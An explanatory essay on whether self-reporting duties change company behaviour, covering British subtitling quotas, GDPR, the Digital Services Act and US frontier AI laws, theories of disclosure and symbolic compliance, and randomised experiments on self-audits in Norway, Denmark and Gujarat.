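# Do periodic self-reporting duties change behaviour in technology regulation?

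## What self-reporting duties are and where they apply

A self-reporting duty is a legal or voluntary obligation on an organisation to report on its own conduct. Technology law relies heavily on such duties. Broadcasters report on how accessible their programmes are to disabled viewers, companies that leak personal data report the leak, online platforms report on the posts they take down, and developers of the most capable AI models report on the dangers of those models. Legislators expect companies to do better at the things they have to report on, but whether they do is an empirical question.

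Subtitling on British television is a simple case. Under the Communications Act 2003, each channel must subtitle a certain percentage of its programme hours, and the media regulator, Ofcom, publishes what each channel achieved. According to Ofcom's *Television and on-demand programme services* (2026), every channel met or exceeded its 2025 requirements for subtitles, signing and audio description (a spoken account of the on-screen action). Streaming services had no quota that year, but Ofcom asked them for figures and 45 providers answered. Of these, 40 (88.9%) offered subtitles, down from 95.5% of those that answered for 2024. If three more of the 45 had offered them, there would have been no fall. Ofcom treats the trends as "indicative only" because different providers answer in different years.

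Channels and streaming services both report, but only the channels had quotas. The channels' perfect score is therefore weak evidence that reporting works, since the quotas could fully explain it. Reporting has a real effect if it changes the conduct or outcome that a report describes, rather than only the report itself.

### Periodic reports, event-triggered reports and standing records

A periodic report falls due at fixed intervals. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD), the EU's law on television and on-demand video, requires regular reports from both companies and governments. Under Article 7, governments must ensure that broadcasters and streaming services report regularly to the national regulator on their progress in accessibility, but the directive does not specify how often. Governments had to report to the European Commission by 19 December 2022 and must do so every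 three years after that.

An event-triggered report falls due when a specified event occurs. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify the authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk (GDPR.eu, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). The Commission has proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The event can also be one that the company plans. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires AI developers to publish a transparency report on or before the day they release a new frontier model. This report, often called a model card or system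 card, states the model's uses and limits and, for the largest developers, summarises the risk assessments.

An organisation keeps a standing record internally and shows it only when asked. Article 30 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires organisations to keep a written record of the personal data they process, the purposes and the recipients, and to show it to the authority on request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission expects this to have some effect on organisations' thinking as well as their paperwork. It states in its *Records of Processing (Article 30) Guidance* that a well-drafted record demonstrates that the organisation has considered the purpose of all its processing.

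The GDPR does not require companies to report periodically to their data protection authority on how their handling of personal data has improved. Evidence about the GDPR therefore concerns records and breach notices, and it applies to yearly progress reports only by analogy.

Some duties apply both on a schedule and when a particular event occurs. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must write a systemic risk assessment, a report on the risks their service creates. In the text from the Council of the European Union, these very large online platforms must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

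### Five features on which duties differ

Who can act on a report depends on who receives it. The DSA makes much of the material public. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a yearly content moderation report from every intermediary and a public database of statements of reasons, which platforms must send each time they remove or restrict content. Very large platforms also publish their risk assessments, though they may cut confidential passages if they send regulators the full version. Under SB 53, developers publish their general safety documents but send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal model use to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal for these summaries. The summaries are exempt from the state's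 public records law, so outside researchers cannot study them.

Reporting intervals run from three months to three years, and some developers can set their own. A very large platform must publish its moderation report every six months. In California, the internal-use summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. New York's RAISE Act has the same three-month interval without that option, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

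Self-reporting duties also differ in form. A channel's subtitling percentage is a fixed measure that anyone can compare with last year's figure or a competitor's. The duty on companies that run on-screen television guides is much looser. According to Ofcom's *Electronic Programme Guide (EPG) Accessibility Report* (2024), they write a yearly statement of the steps they have taken and plan to take for disabled users. Such a statement can be accurate every year without showing whether the company is making progress. Early DSA reports were closer to this looser kind, and the European Commission says they varied so much in format and categories that services were difficult to compare. A common template has applied to data from July 2025, and the Commission notes that readers can now compare platforms' moderation decisions on, for instance, scams or the protection of minors. However, a count of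 removals does not show whether the platform removed the right things.

Verification means that someone other than a report's author checks it against evidence the author does not control. The DSA has the strictest verification rules. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditors access to data and premises, and receive an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*; California and New York have no such rule. In 2015, according to a notice on WiredGov, reviewers from the University of Roehampton analysed broadcasters' own measurements of subtitle quality. This outside check counts as verification only if the reviewers could check the measurements against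 the programmes themselves.

Penalties for bad or false reports also vary widely. The DSA text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover for breach of a duty, while Prighter gives a ceiling of 1% for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's maximums were ten times higher before the legislature amended the act, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The current state penalties are small for "large developers", a class limited to companies that take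 in more than $500 million a year.

### The regimes side by side

Voluntary and compulsory reporting overlap in the AI regimes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies. The UK government said at the close that companies that had not yet published safety frameworks had promised to do so before the next summit. A safety framework, or frontier AI framework, is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive details to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

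The second voluntary scheme is closer to a periodic report. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies answer structured questions about the 11 actions in a G7 code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name and now invites companies to update them yearly.

Companies may choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act binds them either way. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories write a framework and a report on each model, and send the model report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the code because signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only under limited conditions. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115* to the act, developers should also report serious incidents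 without undue delay.

| Regime | Recipient | Timing | Form | Check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMSD, Article 7 | National regulator; governments report to the Commission | "Regular" for companies; every three years for governments | Left to each country | None in Article 7 | Left to each country |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | No periodic report; breach notice within 72 hours; record on request | Set list of contents | The authority, if it asks | Fines |
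| DSA | Public and regulators | Yearly; six-monthly for very large platforms; at each removal | Template for figures, free text for risks | Yearly audit of very large platforms | Up to 6% of turnover |
| Voluntary AI commitments | Mostly the public | Once, or yearly by invitation | Free text, partly under set questions | None built in | Reputation |
| Frontier AI laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Public; state agency in confidence | Three-monthly, yearly, at each release, after incidents | Free text under set topics | Yearly audit in Illinois only, from 2028 | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeats outside California |

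### Four things a duty may change

A reporting duty can succeed in four ways, each harder to achieve than the one before: the company files the report, the report is accurate, the company changes what it does internally, and the public is better off.

Filing is the easiest behaviour to observe, and even that is uncertain when it is voluntary. The OECD's first Hiroshima round in 2025 produced 25 reports. According to *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, a civil society group that takes part in the process, 25 organisations had published reports as of 4 May 2026.

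A regulator that only counts submissions could receive every required filing and not notice that all of them were wrong. A company can also report accurately without changing its conduct. A streaming service that truthfully reports subtitles on 60% of its hours every year fully meets a pure reporting duty, even though its subtitling has not improved. This is box-ticking, which scholars call symbolic compliance, where a company meets the form of a duty without changing the conduct the duty is meant to improve. More accurate reporting can even make conduct look worse. If a company starts logging incidents that it used to miss, its reported total rises even though its safety has not changed.

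Internal change is harder to observe from outside, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that companies in the Hiroshima scheme said the exercise benefited them internally. That may well be true, but companies that volunteered for a scheme have some reason to speak well of it. Some internal changes also serve only the report, as when a company creates a team to collect figures and draft the yearly document but may not change the service being reported on.

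A company's sincere internal efforts can still fail to reach the public. Some streaming providers told Ofcom that they were ready to supply audio description but that certain platforms could not receive or play it. Blind viewers on those platforms gain nothing from the providers' work, however accurately the providers report it.

For frontier AI, the public outcome is harder still to measure. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody can track events of that size year by year, as Ofcom tracks subtitled hours, and a year without one could be due to good safety work or to luck.

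### Why the question is hard to study

Self-reports are often the only data available. Ofcom's voluntary survey contains nothing about the streaming services that did not reply, and these may well be the ones with the least to report. Where a duty creates the first measurements, there is no earlier data to compare them with. A change in how a company counts can also look like a change in what it does. Ofcom left Amazon out of part of its comparison between 2024 and 2025 because Amazon presents its data differently from other providers. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, which will give the public even less to work with.

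A second difficulty is that most of these laws apply to everyone at once. All online intermediaries in the EU came under the DSA's yearly reporting rule on 17 February 2024. That leaves researchers without a similar group outside the rule for a difference-in-differences study, which compares change over time in the two groups. Size thresholds help a little, since a platform with 44 million users is much like one with 46 million. But platforms just under the DSA's threshold still have to file the yearly report, and few companies train frontier models at all.

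Companies also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to reporting. Ofcom's *Television and on-demand programme services* (2022) reports that disruption in autumn 2021 reduced subtitles and other access services on a number of British channels, and that levels returned to normal in the first half of 2022. Anyone who started measuring at the low point would have found a large improvement, even though the duty had not changed. Subtitles have also become more common in adverts, although the quotas apply to programmes. Advanced Television's *Data* (2026) cites figures from XR Extreme Reach, an advertising technology company, showing that the share of British adverts with subtitles rose from 27% in 2024 to 54% in early 2026. The figures are the vendor's own, but they suggest that subtitling can double in two years without a reporting duty.

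Frontier AI developers began publishing safety frameworks before the law required them to. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that this was already an industry practice among the major developers, but justified the act on the ground that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A developer may therefore have published a framework in 2026 because of the statute, the Seoul promise or what competitors were doing, and the document would look much the same in each case.

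## Theories of why a report would change behaviour

There are four main theories of why a reporting duty would or would not change what a company does. Economists of law enforcement treat a self-report as a confession, which a company makes when it expects silence to turn out worse. Scholars of disclosure focus on how readers' choices can put pressure on the company. Other scholars think that the measuring and planning behind a report change a company even if nobody reads the report. Sociologists of law are more pessimistic and argue that many companies produce the paperwork without changing what they do. Each theory could be right about some companies, but the theories differ on which reports should matter, so evidence can count for or against them.

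### Deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some of those who cause harm. A company that stays silent pays a fine *F* only if the authority catches it, which happens with probability *p*, so silence costs it *p* × *F* on average. A company that reports itself pays a smaller sanction *r* for certain. A company that cares only about its average costs will therefore report when *r* is less than *p* × *F*.

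Suppose the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is 1,000. Staying silent then costs a company 100 on average, so it will report itself if the sanction for doing so is slightly lower, say 99. If the chance of detection falls to 2%, silence costs only 20 and the company stops reporting. The authority could restore reporting by lowering the sanction to 19, but this would not restore deterrence. A company that gains 50 from the harmful act would now commit it, report it and keep 31.

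Even with detection at 10%, self-reporting has almost no effect on conduct in this example. The harmful act costs the company 100 on average if it stays silent and 99 if it reports, so a company that would gain 120 goes ahead in both cases. The advantages Kaplow and Shavell identify are that the authority saves the cost of detecting companies that report, and that those companies face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. If 1,000 chemical spills have occurred and the authority investigates one in ten, it carries out 100 investigations. If the companies behind 900 of the spills report them, it needs only 10 investigations to keep the same odds of detection for the rest. To make companies more careful, the authority would have to spend the savings on more investigations or raise the fine.

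Publicity makes a company less willing to confess. If the company loses 50 in business whenever its offence becomes known, being caught costs it 1,050 instead of 1,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is 105, while confessing costs 50 plus the sanction. The company will therefore report only if the sanction is below 55, rather than below 100 as it would without publicity. A duty to confess in public thus needs a higher chance of detection or a lighter sanction than a duty to confess in private.

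The model fits breach notices better than yearly progress reports. A British channel that reports missing its subtitle quota is admitting a breach, but a streaming service with no quota has no breach to admit, however little it subtitles. Fear of a penalty can still lead the service to report its figure accurately, if someone checks the figure and can punish a false one.

Without such checks, official statements can differ greatly from practice. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store after the EU's top court in 2020 struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The companies' privacy policies diverged from their actual transfers of data abroad. Some of this may have been carelessness rather than concealment, but either way a regulator who relied on the policies would probably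 have undercounted the breaches. If self-reporting works through deterrence, reports should be more honest when false ones are more likely to be detected. Researchers have tested this prediction in randomised experiments.

### Pressure from readers

People who read a company's report may be able to take their business elsewhere, even though most of them cannot fine the company. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied laws that make organisations regularly publish comparable facts about themselves, an approach they later called targeted transparency. In their account, the law produces new information, which readers notice, weigh up and act on. The organisation then notices what the readers did, works out why, and responds.

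Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are a simple example of how readers' reactions to published information could change behaviour. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. A diner who sees a C may eat elsewhere, and a manager who connects the lost business with the grade may clean up the kitchen. However, government inspectors award the grades, so the example supports the theory about readers but does not show that self-reports would work as well.

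For a report to change behaviour in this way, both readers and companies have to build the information into decisions they already make. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call this "double-sided embeddedness" and consider it the most important condition for success. This condition is hard to meet, and the process can fail at any step.

A report may fail to change behaviour because its information is wrong. US employers must post safety sheets wherever workers use hazardous chemicals, but one analysis found that only 51% of the sheets were even partly accurate in every section. Workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. People may also not see the information when they make a decision, as when home buyers choose a house without seeing the local factory's pollution figures. Even readers who understand a report may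 be unable to act on it. For example, a worker who learns that a chemical is dangerous cannot always change jobs.

Companies may also miss the signal or be slow to act on it. A car maker needs three to four years to design a new model, however quickly buyers react to a poor safety rating. Hospitals may have no way to learn how worried patients are about medical errors. Some companies respond in ways that do not help. Journalists treated the weight of toxic chemicals that US factories released as a measure of danger, which encouraged managers to cut the total weight rather than the most harmful substances. Other factories made "paper" reductions by changing how they estimated their releases. Fung and colleagues say a law has effects when people change what they do, but is effective only when those changes serve the law's purpose.

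A report can put pressure on a company when officials use it, even if the public does not. Few home buyers or job seekers used the data on toxic releases, but federal regulators did, because they had long lacked reliable figures. Bank regulators consider data on mortgage lending when they decide whether to approve a merger. The confidential summaries that AI developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services could create similar pressure, but only if officials read them and can act on them.

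Companies often act before any reader does. US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. This theory is hard to test because a study that starts on the day of the first report will miss the early changes, and a company may respond to readers who never appear. That effect would probably fade as companies learn that nobody is reading. Publication can also help people inside the company. A safety officer, for example, may use the threat of bad publicity to win support for changes that managers had rejected.

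Fung and colleagues used other researchers' measurements of effects to rate eight US disclosure systems, and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. The systems they chose were mature, well studied and backed by strong public mandates, so a new reporting duty may well do worse. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) looked at eighteen policies, some outside the United States, and found that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

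### Internal management

A company might also change its behaviour because of what it learns while preparing a report, even if nobody outside the company reads it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed laws that make companies study a risk and plan for it but let them choose the measures. They count disclosure rules as an elementary form of this approach when the aim is to make managers more aware of the harm their company does.

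The approach suits problems where the regulator can neither measure the outcome easily nor prescribe one solution for every company. Food contamination is an example, because factories differ and laboratory results sometimes arrive after the meat has shipped. Frontier AI seems to be another, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of safety. In such cases companies usually know more about their own risks than inspectors do, and the difficulty is getting them to examine those risks.

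A company may not look for savings even when it might find them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a planning study has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will not pay $150,000 for it. If the law requires the study, one company in ten finds the saving and takes it without being required to, because it has already paid for the study.

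A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals follows this logic. Companies that use large quantities must work out how they could use less and send planning reports to the state, but they do not have to carry out their plans, and the public cannot see them. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging for the theory, since neither public pressure nor a legal duty forced them to go ahead. But the facilities were describing their own conduct, "some" could mean one small project, and a number of them might have made the changes anyway. A state-authorised planner also had to certify each plan, which provided a check.

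This reasoning fails when a study could reveal a problem that is expensive to fix. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the company discovers a danger to the public and the regulator makes it spend $2 million on a remedy. On average the company now loses $100,000 from the study, before counting the cost of doing it, so it would rather not know. If the law requires the study, the company has a reason to leave the danger out of its report. Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most often lack enough incentive either to make a plan or to carry it out, in which case the regulator has to enforce both.

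Enforcing both takes staff and expertise. Under US food safety rules of this kind, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of the inspections, the production line that inspectors had picked was not running, so they could only review the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

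If internal management is the main mechanism, confidential reports should work about as well as public ones, and most of the resulting changes should be cheap or profitable. The first report should also lead to more changes than the fifth, because companies tend to find the easiest improvements first.

### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists of law have reasons to doubt the Irish data protection authority's view that a well-drafted record is a sign of real thought. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how American employers responded to laws against race and sex discrimination by writing policies, running training courses and setting up diversity offices. Many of these measures achieved little.

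Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains how companies shape the law that is supposed to constrain them, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity. An ambiguous law leaves compliance staff to decide what it means in practice. They tend to frame the law in terms of efficiency and legal risk, and lose sight of the equality or consumer protection that legislators wanted. As their policies and training courses spread, judges and policymakers start to accept them as evidence of compliance.

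*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, lists three factors that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries between the law and the company. At least the first two apply to free-text reports on AI risk.

Waldman argues that training, audits and paper trails are taking the place of real privacy protection. Clear rules do not prevent this if they concern only process, because companies can use software to produce the required paper trail. Waldman also accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers. The argument draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and on product demonstrations and industry literature. Research of this kind provides good evidence of how symbolic compliance happens, but weaker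 evidence of how common it is. It cannot establish whether privacy would be better or worse without the duties.

Outside checks can become symbolic too. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors probably also have an incentive to please the companies that hire them. The same concern applies to the DSA, under which platforms pay for their own audits.

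Requiring numbers makes reports less vague and box-ticking easier to spot. But once a number matters, companies have a reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest, a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, point out that hospitals which must disclose some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow, or discourage the admission of high-risk patients. Financial reporting has the same problem, despite its detailed rules and independent auditors. When investors became obsessed with quarterly earnings in the 1990s, Enron and WorldCom kept large expenses off their balance sheets to meet expectations. A platform that regulators judge by how fast it removes illegal posts could likewise improve its figure by accepting more mistaken removals.

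### Three fallacies in AI data disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, apply several of these ideas to laws that make AI developers describe their training data. One of their main examples is California's AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their datasets. They argue that policymakers commit three fallacies, each by overlooking a gap.

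The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, a writer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book learns almost nothing from a statement that the data includes copyrighted works. The writer would need a way to ask about that book and get a yes or no answer, which no current policy requires developers to provide.

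California's AB 2013 imposes a reporting duty but does not assign its enforcement to any agency. The state's Attorney General could sue under the general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a developer that admits to using copyrighted or personal data risks much larger claims under other laws. Deterrence is therefore weak, because staying silent is cheaper than disclosing, and Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally decide not to comply. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a false summary of training data, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it.

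Food labels have a similar history, although advocates of AI disclosure often cite them as a model. The FDA found in random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

Companies can publish accurate information without changing their practices, which is called an impact gap. For disclosure to change those practices, readers have to understand the information, have an alternative, and push companies in the right direction. Someone who objects to training AI on copyrighted text may have no good alternative, because developers often train models on as much of the internet as they can. Developers can also meet a disclosure duty with phrases as vague as "publicly available online content". Pressure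 can also make the information worse. After a US law required food labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting than for leaving it out.

Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could interpret them for everyone else. This might solve the problem of people not understanding disclosures, but it would not give customers an alternative. The evidence for the impact gap comes mostly from other fields, such as home loans, privacy policies and food, so the gap is still a prediction for AI developers.

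### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most on reports that nobody reads or checks. Only the internal management theory gives much reason to expect such reports to improve anything.

- Deterrence: companies will leave breaches out of an unchecked report. It makes little difference whether the public reads it, as long as an authority does. Free text makes concealment easier, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.
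- Pressure from readers: an unread report changes nothing, except where a company expects readers and acts early. If nobody checks the report, readers may reward companies that merely look good. Free text weakens the pressure because readers cannot easily compare companies.
- Internal management: an unread or unchecked report can still lead to changes that pay for themselves, but rarely to costly ones. Free text may even help, because each company can examine its own risks.
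- Symbolic compliance: companies will tend to tick boxes in all three cases. Checks help only if the checker looks at conduct as well as paperwork, and if numbers replace free text, some companies will manage the numbers.

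## Randomised experiments on self-reports and inspections

Ordinary inspection records are a poor test of whether the risk of detection makes reports more honest, because inspectors tend to visit companies they already suspect. Inspected companies can then look worse than the rest even if the inspections improve them. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which companies an authority inspects or asks for a report. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar at the start, so any later difference is probably an effect of the inspection or the request.

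Three randomised experiments are relevant to self-reporting. They involved importers in Norway, taxpayers in Denmark and factories in India, so they apply to platforms and AI developers only by analogy.

### Importers in Norway

In 2007, Norway's environmental regulator began systematically enforcing rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods. Until then it had acted only on tip-offs. It had a customs list of about 2,000 companies that imported goods such as electronics and toys from Asia, but it knew little about which of them broke the rules. It therefore chose companies by lottery, giving better odds to those that could do more harm. Telle (2012) analysed the 534 resulting audits carried out up to 2010 in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*.

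In 114 of the audits, an official visited the company and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the company filled in the same form and posted it back. The regulator's staff read all the forms and found at least one violation at 54% of the visited companies, but at only 30% of those that audited themselves. A lottery had decided who got a visit, so the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore missed roughly four in ten of the violators that a visit would have exposed.

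Some of these companies may not have been lying. A company cannot report a substance it does not know is illegal, and Telle accepts that ignorance may explain part of the gap. The regulator also did not record how serious each violation was, so the unreported ones could have been mostly minor. In either case, a regulator that relied on the forms would have undercounted violators.

The experiment also tested a threat. Before the first audits, a random group of importers received a letter announcing that the regulator would audit more companies and could report serious violations to the police. When the audits came, 41% of the companies that had received the letter were in violation, compared with 33% of those that had not. This is the opposite of the intended effect, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Telle suggests that the regulator's leniency may explain why the letter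 did not work. A company caught for the first time normally received a warning and a deadline, and faced penalties only if it ignored them. In the deterrence model, the letter raised the chance of detection, but the fine for a first offence was close to zero, so the expected penalty for not reporting was still close to zero.

Going through an audit had a much clearer effect. Of the companies that had not had an audit the previous year, 41% were in violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower among companies an inspector had visited the previous year, and 12 points lower among those that had only audited themselves.

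The 12-point fall is especially relevant because it comes from something close to a randomised test of a self-reporting duty. It suggests that filling in a form about its own conduct can make a company behave better, as the internal management theory predicts. However, the regulator read these forms and could follow up with a warning, so the effect may have come from the regulator's response. It is also unclear how much of the fall was real, because most audits were self-audits and a company filling in the form for the second time may have learned which answers cause trouble. Telle found a similar overall effect after adjusting for the type of audit in the second year, but that adjustment cannot show whether companies had become better at hiding problems. Inspecting every company in the second year would have shown how much of the fall was real.

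### Taxpayers in Denmark

A tax return is also a self-report, and some of what it contains is easy to check. Employers and banks tell the Danish tax authority what they have paid people, so a worker who leaves out a salary will almost certainly be caught. But no one else reports what a self-employed plumber earns in cash.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest (about 2.8% of tax owed, according to Telle) because third parties report most Danish income. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay what they owe because they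 could not get away with cheating, rather than because they are unwilling to cheat.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the type of income people earned was not randomly assigned. Business owners may have different attitudes to tax from employees, and their income is harder to calculate. But auditors probably miss some cash income, so the true gap may be wider than the one they found.

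The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups. Unlike the Norwegian letter, these stated an exact probability of an audit, 50% for some people and 100% for others. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that the effect was larger when the stated probability was higher.

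Telle calls the effects of the letters surprisingly small, given such high probabilities, and notes that a past audit raised reported income by only about 1%. But most people could have hidden only the small part of their income that they report themselves. If a tenth of someone's income is self-reported, a 1% rise in the total is a 10% rise in the self-reported part.

The Danish and Norwegian letters together suggest that a threat of checks improves reports when it is specific and believable, and when the consequences of being caught are serious. A general announcement of more scrutiny may do nothing. The Danish study is weaker evidence about conduct outside the report, because an accurate return is most of what income tax law requires of people, whereas an accurate pollution report is useful only if it leads to less pollution.

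### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Many hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and reports the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as large platforms do under the DSA. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

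*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 factories, most of them in textiles. About half kept the old system. The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of the others and paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more.

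Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

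Under the new arrangement, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories that were not paying them, so better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the fall.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that emissions at factories in the new scheme were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Judging by the audit reports alone, the reform would have appeared to increase pollution, because the factories' auditors had stopped hiding violations.

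Conduct improved much more narrowly than accuracy. Factories mainly cut water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. When a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties if it reported honestly.

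The size of the fall is also uncertain. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations. Roughly 30% of factories also submitted no audit in any given year, and the reform did not clearly change that share.

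### Why the parts of the Gujarat reform belong together

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can go on inventing numbers. If someone checks their work but factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And auditors assigned by the regulator will still measure carelessly if the fee does not cover the cost of doing it properly. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, because auditors reported much more pollution from the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus began at every factory in the new scheme at once, so something else could have caused the increase.

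More checking does not always lead to better conduct. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, in which doubling the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories raised compliance only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for violating the standards, but that the effects on more important outcomes were weaker. The extra inspections, which were random, found fewer extreme polluters than those that officials chose themselves. Random checks may therefore help keep auditors honest but be a poor way to find the worst offenders, whom experienced inspectors often already suspect.

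The researchers tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. In 2012 the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics, and the regulator introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. The experiment lasted only two years, so it does not show whether auditors and back-checkers would start to collude once they knew each other.

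### From factories to technology companies

The case for independent payment and back-checking probably applies to technology companies, because auditors paid by platforms have the same conflict of interest. The experiments provide much less evidence on the other theories. None randomly assigned companies to publish their reports, for example, so there is no evidence from them on whether pressure from readers works.

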